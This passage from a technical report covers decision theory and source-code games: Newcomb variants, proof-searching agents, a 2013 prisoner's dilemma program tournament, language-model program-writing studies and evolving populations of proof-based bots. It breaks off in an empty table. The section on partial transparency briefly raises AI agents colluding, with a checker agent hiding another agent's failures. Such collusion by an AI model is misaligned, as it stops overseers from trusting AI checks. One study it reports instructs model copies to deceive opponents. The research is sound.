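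If the seller planned to sell the buyer a box and then charge a small fee to take it back, he could foresee that he would regret the purchase and decline it. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore put the fee first. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes, and he foresees that he will buy one and lose $0.25 on average. So he pays the $0.20, a certain loss that he could have avoided by declining both offers.

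Choosing a policy in advance defeats Counterfactual Blackmail but protects him only partly here. If he evaluates complete plans on Monday by their causal effects, he sees that buying nothing on Tuesday is better than paying to cancel, so he declines Monday's offer and avoids the certain loss. But because the prediction was fixed on Sunday, buying a box still looks like the best plan to him, and on Tuesday he loses $0.25 on average. A functional decision theorist, who doesn't treat the prediction as fixed, would buy nothing.

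Risk aversion may also protect the buyer. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, shows that a risk-averse causal agent can play safe in a close relative of the adversarial offer. But the seller can often overcome this caution by offering a larger prize. At 75% accuracy, she still profits on average with a $3.90 prize. At 99%, she could offer $99, and the buyer would see at least an even chance of winning $98 against a possible loss of $1.

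Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more thorough change. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and one in which box 2 is, and value each box by the set that makes it worth least. Neither box would then be worth its $1 price. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better under every set of probabilities.

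## What happens in Newcomb's problem when the agent can simulate the predictor?

In the 0-to-10 game, the player who could foresee a demand for $9 ended up with $1. Gary Drescher found a similar weakness in Newcomb's problem. In April 2010, he adapted prisoner's dilemmas that Wei Dai and others had been discussing into a version of the problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. Vladimir Slepnev published it in May 2011 under the name "agent simulates predictor".

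The boxes are the same as before, but the predictor is too weak to run the agent. It knows only in general terms how the agent makes decisions and how much it can compute. The agent follows updateless decision theory and can run the predictor's whole program. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and finds out whether the opaque box is full.
2. It treats the result as a fact that its choice can't affect. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the result, so the agent takes both.
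3. The predictor can work out steps 1 and 2 without running the agent, because they hold for any agent of this kind with enough computing power. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty.
4. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

An agent too slow to run the predictor could have taken one box, and a predictor that foresaw this would have given it $1,000,000. As in the 0-to-10 game, updateless decision theory doesn't prevent the loss, because the agent treats the results of its own calculations as settled.

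The prediction depends on the agent throughout, because a different agent would have led the predictor to a different conclusion. The agent overlooks this dependence once it has calculated the prediction. The problem can look contradictory because the prediction seems to depend on the agent in step 3 but not in step 2.

An agent that can simulate the predictor can make the prediction wrong by doing the opposite of whatever the simulation shows, but it wouldn't gain any money by doing so. If the predictor fills the box only when it can prove that the agent will take just that box, it will find no such proof and leave the box empty. The agent would then take only the empty box and get nothing.

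### Agents that search for proofs

Drescher's argument relies on an informal idea of what an agent regards as depending on its choice. One way to make this exact is to define an agent that looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take this action, I get this payoff". Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, starts with the ordinary Newcomb's problem, written as a program:

```
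def world():
    opaque_box = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 1:
        return opaque_box
    return opaque_box + 1000
```

The program `world` calls `agent()` once for the prediction and again for the actual choice. The agent returns 1 to take the opaque box alone and 2 to take both. It has the source code of `world` and of itself. It can prove from the code of `world` alone that "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000" and "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000". If it compares these two payoffs, it takes one box.

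But the agent might find other proofs first. Suppose the agent returns 2. Then "if agent() = 1, then world() = 0" is true because its first part is false, and a formal system that can work through the agent's program can prove it. An agent that found this proof first would conclude that taking one box earns nothing and take both, which would make the statement true. Such a proof is called spurious because it is valid but doesn't show what the agent would have earned by taking one box.

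An earlier version of the agent considered only proofs up to a fixed length. Slepnev objected that this length was arbitrary and could not be derived from the `world` program. Another suggestion was to ignore an if-then statement if the shortest way to prove it was to disprove its first part. Slepnev replied that someone could change the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. The agent's choice would then depend on the order in which it found its proofs.

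The solution in Slepnev's model, which he developed with Vladimir Nesov, is a rule that the agent applies before comparing payoffs. If the formal system proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent takes that action immediately. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe.

The rule excludes spurious proofs. Suppose the system proves that taking one box pays $0. It also proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000. Since `world()` can't return both numbers, the system can prove that the agent doesn't take one box. But the rule then makes the agent take one box, so the system has proved something false. This can't happen if the system is sound, so the agent never has to apply the rule, and the only payoffs it can prove are $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both.

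To know that the rule doesn't apply, the agent must know that no proof, however long, shows that it won't take the action. This requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov 2012) describes a version that a real computer could run. If the intended proofs are at most L steps long, a spurious proof of the same length, combined with an intended one, would prove that the agent won't take the action in only slightly more than 2L steps. The agent therefore needs to apply the rule only to proofs up to about that length, though its designer has to know L.

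These agents take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem because they can prove that the prediction matches their choice. The discussion of Slepnev's oracle model lists the agent-simulates-predictor problem among those the model has no good answer for. In that problem, the predictor doesn't call `agent()`, and the agent has another way to find out what is in the box.

### Stronger axioms and longer searches

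An agent can have an advantage over its predictor by searching through more proofs, or by starting from stronger axioms, which let it prove things that no search from weaker axioms would find. Patrick LaVictoire compared these advantages by giving one to the agent and the other to the predictor, then swapping them.

The weaker axioms are Peano arithmetic (PA), and the stronger ones are ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. Whoever has ZFC can search only proofs up to some large length N, while whoever has PA has no length limit.

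The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the action in the first proof it finds, or both boxes if it finds none. The predictor fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box.

Both cases use the same lemma. If a program always returns 1 or 2 within a known time, ZFC has a short proof that the program returns 1 exactly when PA proves that it does. If PA proves that the program returns 1, then it does, because PA is sound. If the program returns 1, then writing out every step it takes gives a PA proof that it does.

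Suppose first that the agent has ZFC and the predictor has PA.

1. The agent's search is limited, so the lemma applies to the agent. It can therefore prove that the opaque box is full exactly when it takes one box.
2. It follows that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000.
3. The agent can't find a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If it did, it would take both, the opaque box would be empty, and ZFC would have proved something false. For the same reason, it finds no proof that one box pays $1,001,000 or that both pay $1,000,000.
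4. The first proof it finds is therefore the one that says one box pays $1,000,000, so it takes one box.
5. The predictor can write out the agent's whole search as a PA proof that the agent takes one box. It fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

With the proof systems and search limits swapped, the agent has PA and a halting oracle, which tells it when a search through infinitely many proofs would fail. The predictor has ZFC and a limited search.

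1. The predictor's program now stops within a known time, so the agent can write out every step of it in PA and prove whether the opaque box is full.
2. If the box is full, the agent can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. This is the first payoff it looks for, so it takes both.
3. If the box is empty, the agent can prove that both boxes pay $1,000 and one box pays $0. It finds no proof of a higher payoff, because PA is sound, so it again takes both.
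4. ZFC has a short proof of all this. The predictor finds it and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

The cases diverge at step 1, where the agent reasons about the opaque box:

| Agent | Predictor | What the agent proves about the box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, limited search | PA, unlimited search | full if and only if it takes one box | takes one box, gets $1,000,000 |
| PA, unlimited search | ZFC, limited search | empty | takes both boxes, gets $1,000 |

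An agent with ZFC can trust the predictor without knowing the prediction. An agent with PA can calculate the prediction but can't prove that the predictor is right, because PA can't even prove that ZFC is consistent. Such an agent is arguably right to take both boxes, since it has no grounds to trust the predictor, but it is still worrying that it proves one box pays nothing and doesn't prove that it pays $1,000,000.

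Giving the agent an axiom that the predictor's system is consistent wouldn't solve the problem. The predictor relies on knowing that the agent's system is consistent, and if two systems of this kind each prove the other consistent, both are inconsistent. The difference between the cases also doesn't depend on the limit N. Using an idea from Jessica Taylor, LaVictoire obtained the same results by replacing the limited and unlimited searches with two oracles, one of which can answer harder questions than the other.

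### Deciding early

If the agent loses money because it knows the prediction, it might do better to choose before calculating the prediction. In Nesov's version of this repair, the predictor searches for a proof that the agent will take one box, and leaves the opaque box empty if it finds none. The agent again plays chicken, this time with the prediction. If it proves within its first M steps that the predictor will predict one box, it takes both.

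This rule is meant to keep the agent from learning the prediction too soon. A sound predictor that expects one-boxing can't be wrong, so the agent can't find the proof that would trigger the rule. The agent can still look for a proof that the predictor would expect one-boxing if the agent took one box. If it finds such a proof early enough, it takes one box without running the predictor. Its decision might then be simple enough for even a weak predictor to foresee.

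Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply expect the agent to take both boxes. If the agent's initial search is long enough to write out the predictor's run, a forecast of one-boxing would trigger the rule and the agent would take both boxes, so the predictor can't make that forecast. Nesov answered that M, the limit on the initial search, must be much too small for this, so that the agent decides long before it could finish the simulation. The repair therefore needs a short proof linking the prediction to the agent's choice, and Nesov suggested only that such an agent might succeed.

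A proof-searching agent also needs to know when to stop, which is hard. Suppose the predictor has PA and the axiom that PA is consistent, while the agent has only PA but much more time. An agent that always stopped early could reason that if it takes one box now, the predictor will find a short proof of this and fill the opaque box. But in other problems, the agent would benefit from thinking longer.

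To do so, the agent would have to prove two things at the same moment, that it is still early enough for the predictor to foresee its choice and that the predictor's limited search produces no false results. The first gets harder to prove the longer the agent thinks, but the second takes more thinking to prove. Because of the bounded version of Löb's theorem, there is probably no moment when the agent can prove both.

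### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that can't prove the predictor's axioms consistent might still think they probably are. Alex Mennen proposed an agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't proved or disproved. If it trusts the predictor's axioms, it expects the prediction to match its choice, so taking one box looks better.

However, Mennen had no proof that the agent would always take one box. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it will take one box and that the predictor has proved this. When the agent considers taking both, it must imagine that the proof was wrong, perhaps because the predictor's axioms were inconsistent. In that case the opaque box might still be full, and taking both would seem to pay $1,001,000. Mennen conceded that the agent seems to behave sensibly only if it doesn't trust itself too much. That would be a serious defect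 in problems where an agent must rely on its own later decisions.

Abram Demski's proposal uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Simulated traders buy and sell bets on statements that the algorithm may later prove or disprove, and the market prices serve as the probabilities. These probabilities improve the longer the market runs. A logical inductor can learn that a stronger proof system is reliable without being able to prove it.

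*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes an agent that thinks in two stages. After a short run of the market, the agent chooses a policy for using the information that the market provides after a much longer run. When it chooses, it doesn't yet know the prediction but already expects the predictor to foresee the policy, so a policy of taking one box looks best. The predictor has less time than the agent's full run takes, but enough to reproduce the short first stage and see which policy the agent chose.

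The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its forecast. Suppose it fills the opaque box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to take one box. The agent can then take one box just over 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise, which earns about $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to the probability that the agent takes one box, an agent that does so with probability p averages

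p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,

so it does best to take one box every time.

The same method makes the agent refuse to pay in XOR Blackmail. But Demski calls the method a "dirty trick", because someone has to choose the length of the first stage well. If the stage is too short, the agent's beliefs are too poor to choose a sensible policy, and if it is too long, the agent already knows the prediction and takes both boxes.

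No single length of deliberation before choosing a policy suits every case. In another example, a predictor asks the agent for money if a distant digit of π is odd. If the digit is even, the predictor gives the agent a larger sum, but only if it expects that the agent would have paid in the odd case. An agent that chooses its policy before it can calculate the digit agrees to pay. If the digit were easier to calculate, the agent would have to choose its policy even earlier, when its beliefs about everything else are worse. Demski offers no general rule for making this trade-off.

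The method's guarantees also apply to the long run, over a series of ever larger problems. An agent playing a single game with an unfamiliar predictor would need some other reason to trust it, such as experience with similar predictors.

Choosing the length of the first stage well doesn't help in a case called Troll Bridge. The agent occasionally experiments with actions it wouldn't otherwise take, to learn their effects. It wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows the bridge up exactly when the agent is experimenting, so crossing is safe at any other time. Demski is fairly sure that the agent will still eventually find an argument, based on Löb's theorem, that crossing is bad whenever it isn't experimenting, and will then cross only as an experiment. This happens however slowly the first stage grows, as long as it keeps growing.

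### Copying the agents that do best

In another proposal, the agent considers how much simpler agents would earn in its place. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) describes an agent with a list of models of its situation, called embedders. An embedder takes an agent's program and returns the payoff that program would receive. The agent discards any embedder that returns the wrong payoff for its own program. It then chooses the remaining embedder with the highest available payoff and copies whichever strategy does best in it.

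In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, the accurate embedder returns $1,000,000 for a program that always takes one box and $1,000 for one that always takes both. Even a weak predictor can predict such simple programs. The agent learns to copy the program that takes one box, so the predictor learns to expect one-boxing and fills the box.

An agent that used a logical inductor to learn the value of each action from experience would end up taking both boxes. To learn both values, it would sometimes have to depart from its usual choice. The predictor is too weak to foresee these rare departures, so they don't affect what it puts in the opaque box. The agent would learn that taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more, take both more often, and eventually get only $1,000 each time.

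But copying a successful agent doesn't always bring that agent's success. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* considers two agents that copy successful strategies in a game of Chicken. Each may use an embedder in which its opponent observes the inserted strategy and responds to it. A program that never swerves does best in this embedder, because the opponent learns to swerve. If both agents copy that program, they crash. The critique suggests that an agent's belief that it can get another agent's payoff by copying its strategy may both let it solve Drescher's problem and make it fail elsewhere.

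The 2018 account's reply is that repeated crashes would correct the agents. The embedder repeatedly predicts that the opponent will swerve, but they crash each time, so the agent discards it. The other embedders in the example recommend swerving. This shows that the agents wouldn't keep driving straight forever, but not that they would avoid crashing while they learned.

The theory also has more general limits, since it covers only single choices, not plans that require several actions, and allows only a finite list of embedders. Suppose the list were infinite, and each embedder predicted that pressing a button would give the agent some number of electric shocks and then a reward on every later press. After any number of shocks, some embedder would still predict a reward on the next press, so the agent would keep pressing.

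Even with a finite list, nobody had established by 2018 when the agent does at least as well as the strategies it can copy. An earlier version, which chose randomly between equally good strategies, failed in a simple game where it had to match the move of an opponent that used the same probabilities but drew its move separately. Always choosing left would have matched every time, as would always choosing right, but the agent copied each strategy half the time and matched in only half the games.

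### An agent that may be the simulation

Neal argues that if the predictor instead simulates the agent, even a causal decision theorist may take one box, because she may be the simulation. In that case, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. This involves no backward causation, because the simulated choice comes before the prediction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had discussed this argument in 2005, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*.

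Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate what this is worth. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, taking one box is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Even a small probability that she is simulated can make taking one box better. If s is that probability, taking one box is better when s × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − s) × $1,000, which happens when s is above about 0.1%. Neal assumes that her choice is not evidence about whether she is real, so she can use the same value of s for both options.

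The argument also works when the predictor is only 75% accurate. Suppose it tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with probability 1/2. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box. Heads leaves one copy of the agent, and tails leaves two, one real and one simulated. Some philosophers would give each side of the coin a probability of 1/2, which makes the chance of being simulated 1/4. Others would give each of the three copies the same weight, which makes it 1/3. Taking one box is better on average by $249,250 on the first view and by about $332,667 on the second.

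Cooper and colleagues ask how far this reasoning extends to cases where nobody literally runs a simulation. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who reasons in a similar way but is more indecisive. Theodora has to choose twice, with her memory erased in between. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability

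1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea would expect the same behaviour if Theodora simulated her three times before each choice, then with probability 5/6 did what most of the simulations did, and otherwise did the opposite. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so she can reason as if she had a 1/7 chance of being real.

When a model like this exists and she gives every copy equal weight, causal decision theory permits whatever policy would have been best to choose in advance, though it may permit others too. An exact model exists only for certain polynomial relationships, but a series of models can approximate any continuous relationship. A predictor that fills the box only above a 95% threshold makes the relationship jump suddenly. In some problems with such jumps, no reasonable way of assigning probabilities to being each copy ensures that causal decision theory always permits the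 best policy.

The $499,500 calculation assumes that a simulated agent cares about the real agent's money, and the main objection is that she may not. If she cares only about what happens to her, she has no reason to help fill a box that someone else will open, especially if she will cease to exist when the simulation ends. She then decides as if she were certainly real, and a real causal agent takes both boxes. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* acknowledges that its case for one-boxing may fail here, but suggests that a designer would want to build an agent that cared about its real counterpart. Giving the agent that goal is a design choice that causal decision theory doesn't require.

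*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* also shares Neal's assumption that a reliable predictor must simulate the agent, since the agent could otherwise base its choice on an internal process that the predictor couldn't follow. But Drescher's predictor forecasts the choice without simulating the agent, because it knows that this kind of agent will take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with an accurate prediction even when nobody runs a copy of the agent, since the prediction matches whatever the agent does. In Drescher's problem, however, the agent has already calculated that the opaque box is empty, so it would need a reason to set that result aside before it could think of its choice as filling the box.

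## What happens when such programs are actually played against each other?

A player can use a program equilibrium to choose her program if she knows what her opponent will submit. In a tournament she has to guess, and her opponents may include CooperateBots, programs that move at random, and programs that crash.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament for readers of the discussion site LessWrong, with a prize of half a bitcoin. Entrants wrote their programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each program played every other program once. In each match, it received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return a move. The tournament used the same payoffs as this report. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if the program had defected, so failing to answer was never better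 than defecting.

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists 21 entries. Each played 20 matches, so every program would have scored 40 if all had cooperated and 20 if all had defected. The average score was 29.4. None of the top three programs read its opponent's code. Margaret Sy won with 39 points with a program that defected at random 80% of the time. The programs in second and third place, with 38 and 36 points, cooperated or defected at random with equal probability.

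With so many random moves, luck mattered a great deal. Three entrants submitted CooperateBot, and their scores were 24, 26 and 28. A reader later ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the results, which changed the ranking:

| Entrant | How the program played | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | cooperated with CooperateBot, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
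| selbram | simulated its opponent, but defected in every original match | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | defected 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | simulated its opponent | 34 | 34.4 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | tossed a coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | tossed a coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| three CooperateBots | always cooperated | 24 to 28 | 26.1 |

The two programs with the best average scores defected against almost every opponent. This worked because many entries cooperated even with programs that defected against them. One participant found that all but two of the programs that had cooperated with selbram's program would also have cooperated with DefectBot.

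Some of the others relied on a test that was easy to pass. The rules included an example of a valid entry, which cooperated with any program that would cooperate with CooperateBot. Quinn's program passes this test and then defects, as OBot does against TitForTatBot. BloodyShrimp added a trick for exploiting other simulators, but reported that it mostly caught programs that ran simple tests like the one in the example.

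Several entrants submitted versions of MimicBot, which works like GroundedFairBot. Copying a simulated move is a poor way to play against a coin-tosser, because the simulated toss doesn't predict the real one. DefectBot averages 2 points against a coin-tosser, while a program that copies the simulated toss defects only half the time and averages 1.5. Four of the 21 entries played at random, so the simulators each scored about two points less in total than if they had always defected against those four.

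Other simulators failed for technical reasons. One, which scored 25, crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other programs. Another, which scored 23, had no time limit on its simulations, so Quinn's nine-second wait made it run out of time. The wait earned Quinn no extra points, since defecting against a program that times out earns 1 point, the same as mutual defection. But it reduced the other program's score from 1 to 0, which helps a player who wants to finish first.

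Selbram had expected many more MimicBots and much more mutual cooperation. Another participant thought the serious entrants had focused on outwitting each other and neglected the simple programs that made up much of the field. A second tournament with the same programs would probably have gone differently, because it is easy to check whether an opponent moves at random and defect if it does. The result is therefore better evidence about that field than about whether reading source code helps.

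A 2014 follow-up used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The programs could run each other but couldn't read each other's code, which ruled out CliqueBot. Of the eleven entries, at least one didn't use simulation and began by playing tit for tat.

### Can language models read the programs?

Writing a good entry was hard in 2013 partly because few people could write a program that could analyze another program. Language models can now read code directly. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well they understand it, using 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model received the code of one strategy and had to predict whether that strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The correct answers came from running the strategies.

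To make sure that the models weren't just recognising famous names such as tit for tat, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed all comments and replaced the names of the strategies. In the hardest version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string:

| Model | Original names | Strategy names replaced | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
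| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The better models scored only a few points lower without the names, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. Strategies that used random numbers were harder to predict. These models are from 2025, and current ones would presumably do better.

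An accuracy of 88% would be enough to support cooperation if a player cooperates when she predicts that her opponent will, and her predictions are equally accurate whatever the opponent does. As with players whose choices tend to match, cooperating with her then yields a higher average payoff than defecting if she is right more than 75% of the time. At 88%, a cooperator averages 1.76 and a defector 1.24. But the benchmark is easier than a real program game would be. The strategies don't read their opponents' code, and the opponent in the test always cooperates, so the model never has to predict a program that is predicting it in return.

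### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play against each other. All the players were copies of Kimi K2, each given one of three sets of instructions. Some were told only to maximise their own payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and the rest to use deception where it helped.

In each match, two models wrote Python programs that played ten rounds of a game. Each program received the other's code as input. The models then saw the code and results and wrote new programs, ten times in all. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated every pairing ten times in two games. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour.

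All three types generally scored best against the cooperative models. The other two types exploited the cooperative ones somewhat, but the deceptive models didn't do much better than their opponents. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the strategies and found that cooperative models mostly wrote defences against their opponents' previous programs and sometimes copied those programs. Deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints with any frequency. GPT-4o judged that fewer than 10% of strategies after the first set of programs were developed without reference to the opponent's last program.

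However, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how each program used its opponent's code and found that this use fell sharply after the first set of programs. The models read the old programs between matches and wrote new ones that responded mainly to the opponent's moves. The programs also became simpler in the prisoner's dilemma, as the models settled on variants of tit for tat, but more complex in the Coin Game. One deceptive model wrote a program that simulated a greedy reply to each of its possible moves and chose the move with the best result.

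This makes it hard to say how much cooperation depended on access to source code, since tit for tat can sustain cooperation over repeated rounds without that access. A one-shot game would have been a cleaner test, because a program there can base its move only on its opponent's code.

To see which type would survive in the long run, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which types that earn more than the population's average become more common and those that earn less become rarer. In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximising type took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on the starting mixture. These results come from one language model and three sets of instructions, and adding a fourth type could change which populations are stable.

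In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini read one player's program and write the best reply to it. The model improved its reply using error messages and the results of trial games. Then the players swapped roles, and the model wrote a reply to the new program. Lin and colleagues tried this on three coordination games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In one, both get 11 if both choose the first action, but both lose 30 if one chooses the first action and the other the second. The programs reached the best outcome almost at once in all three games.

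They did less well at a harder task, in which two players on a grid had to stand next to each piece of food and pick it up together. Some runs came close to the best result Lin and colleagues had seen, but the average varied widely and fell in the later stages.

Nobody can gain by exploiting the other player in these games, so they don't test whether a program can cooperate safely. The language model reads the opponent's code while writing its program, as the exploiter did when choosing which program to submit, but the finished programs don't read each other's code. If each finished program is a best reply to the other, the result is an ordinary equilibrium of the base game. Getting both players to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would require programs that respond to each other.

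### Populations of proof-searching programs

Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that do respond to each other, including DupocBot and CupodBot. They used their theorems to work out what each pair would do if both could search for long enough proofs, but did not run the programs. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone.

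Their main collection has eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, DBot, OBot, EBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. EBot defects against any program that cooperates with DefectBot. It cooperates with the rest if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent. Some programs in their wider collection come from the 2013 tournament, and OBot follows the same rule as an entry that scored 32 there.

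If players can randomise over which of the eight programs to submit, the game has infinitely many equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues describe them all by listing 21 "extreme" equilibria, which are the corner points of the set. The others are mixtures of these. They fall into three groups:

| Chance of mutual cooperation | Extreme equilibria | Average payoff | What the players submit |
|---|---|---|---|
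| 100% | 16 | 2 | DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both |
| 11/18, or about 61% | 1 | 1.5 | CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third and EBot a sixth |
| 0% | 4 | 0 | DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot at least one time in nine. A smaller share wouldn't deter exploitation. Suppose a player submits CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t and DupocBot otherwise. An opponent who switches to DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the other two, so she averages 3c. This must not exceed the 2 she would earn by cooperating, so c can be at most 2/3. If she switches to OBot, she earns 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against DupocBot, which requires

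2c + 3t ≤ 2.

With c at its maximum of 2/3, t can be at most 2/9, which leaves 1/9 for DupocBot.

The 1/9 figure depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs used elsewhere in this report, an unsuccessful defector gets 1 instead of 0, so defecting is less risky. The conditions become c ≤ 1/2 and c + 2t ≤ 1, and DupocBot's share must be at least 1/4.

Whether DupocBot is needed for a cooperative equilibrium also depends on which other programs are available. Two copies of CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, also form a cooperative equilibrium, so DupocBot is no longer needed once players can submit CIMCIC. Adding CliqueBot would have the same effect.

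### Which equilibrium does a population reach?

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium among the eight programs, so Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to see whether populations would end up defecting. They started with 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and all of them ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived every time and made up between 15% and 100% of the final population. In 955 populations, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside it.

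DupocBot can spread even where defection is common. In a population of mostly DefectBots, it earns 0 against them, which is what they earn against each other. But it earns 2 whenever it meets another DupocBot, so its average is higher and its share grows. Once everyone cooperates, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot earn as much as DupocBot, so selection does not remove them. If they became too common, the population would be vulnerable to DefectBot or OBot.

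This result is very different from that of the 2013 tournament, where defecting scored well. The tournament lasted one generation, so exploitable cooperators stayed in the field however badly they did. In a population that evolves, those cooperators eventually die out, leaving exploiters with no programs to exploit. The simulated populations also contained no random programs and no bugs, and all the proof-searching programs had the same limit on proof length.

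Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulation with three other collections:

| Programs | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| the original eight | 100% |
| without CupodBot | 100% |
| with CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot added | 97.5% |
| with CIMCIC and DIMDID added as well | 100% |

DIMDID is the mirror image of CIMCIC and defects if it can prove that its own defection implies its opponent's. DupocTrollBot causes the failures in the third row, because DefectBot earns 3 points against it and DupocBot earns none. When DupocBot is already rare, this disadvantage can keep it from spreading for a very long time. Adding CIMCIC solves the problem, because DupocTrollBot cooperates with CIMCIC.

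Two pairings among the original eight depend on the open question of how long it takes to prove that another search has failed. The results above assume that such proofs don't fit within the programs' limits. If they do fit, DupocBot cooperates with DBot and EBot instead of exploiting them. In that case, 959 of 1,000 populations still reached full cooperation, but the other 41 were defecting when the simulation ended.

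These four collections overlap heavily, and all include DupocBot. The results show that cooperation survives small changes to the list of programs, but not what would happen if the list were drawn up independently or if new programs appeared as the population evolved.

### Partial transparency

All these programs can read each other's full code. Duclaux and colleagues also wanted to know what happens when programs can't, because the researchers are concerned about collusion between AI systems. If one AI agent is supposed to check another's work, the two may cooperate by agreeing to hide each other's failures. Real agents would probably know something about each other, such as which company made them, without being able to read each other's full code.

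In the model of partial transparency, each program receives a belief about its opponent, which is a list of the programs it might be facing with a probability for each. A rule fixed in advance assigns a belief to each opponent. If the rule always assigns 100% probability to the actual opponent, the programs are fully transparent. If it assigns the same belief to every opponent, the belief is useless, and submitting a program amounts to choosing an action in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

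TauDupocBot is the version of DupocBot that works with such lists, and Duclaux and colleagues call its threshold α the program's caution. The other seven programs have counterparts with the same kind of threshold, and each counterpart applies the original program's test to every opponent on the list.

TauDupocBot can be exploited if its real opponent is one it considered unlikely. A second weakness is that each proof it finds shows only that a program would cooperate if it knew for certain that it was facing TauDupocBot. In the real game, the opponent, like TauDupocBot, receives only a belief about whom it is facing, and may defect because it is unsure.

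### How much transparency does cooperation need?

Duclaux and colleagues built beliefs that assign the highest probabilities to the programs most similar to the real opponent. They measured similarity in two ways. The behavioural measure is how many of the eight programs the two being compared treat differently. DefectBot and OBot are 1 apart, because they differ only in how they treat CooperateBot, while DefectBot and CooperateBot are 8 apart. The textual measure is the number of changes needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, divided by the size of the larger program.

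If d is the distance between the real opponent and some other program, that program's probability is proportional to

exp(−d/T),

where T controls how vague the belief is. With the behavioural measure and T = 1, a program facing DefectBot would receive a belief that its opponent is DefectBot with probability 69%, OBot with 26% and DupocBot with 3%, with about 2% left for the other five. As T approaches zero, the belief singles out the real opponent, unless another program behaves identically.

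To compare the two measures, Duclaux and colleagues calculated what fraction of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity a signal removes on average. They call this the transparency level, t. A player who thinks all eight programs are equally likely starts with log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. On average, 1.5 bits remain at t = 0.5 and none remain at t = 1.

They then varied t in steps of 0.01 and looked for the lowest level at which full cooperation became an equilibrium:

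| Caution (α) | Behavioural signals | Textual signals |
|---|---|---|
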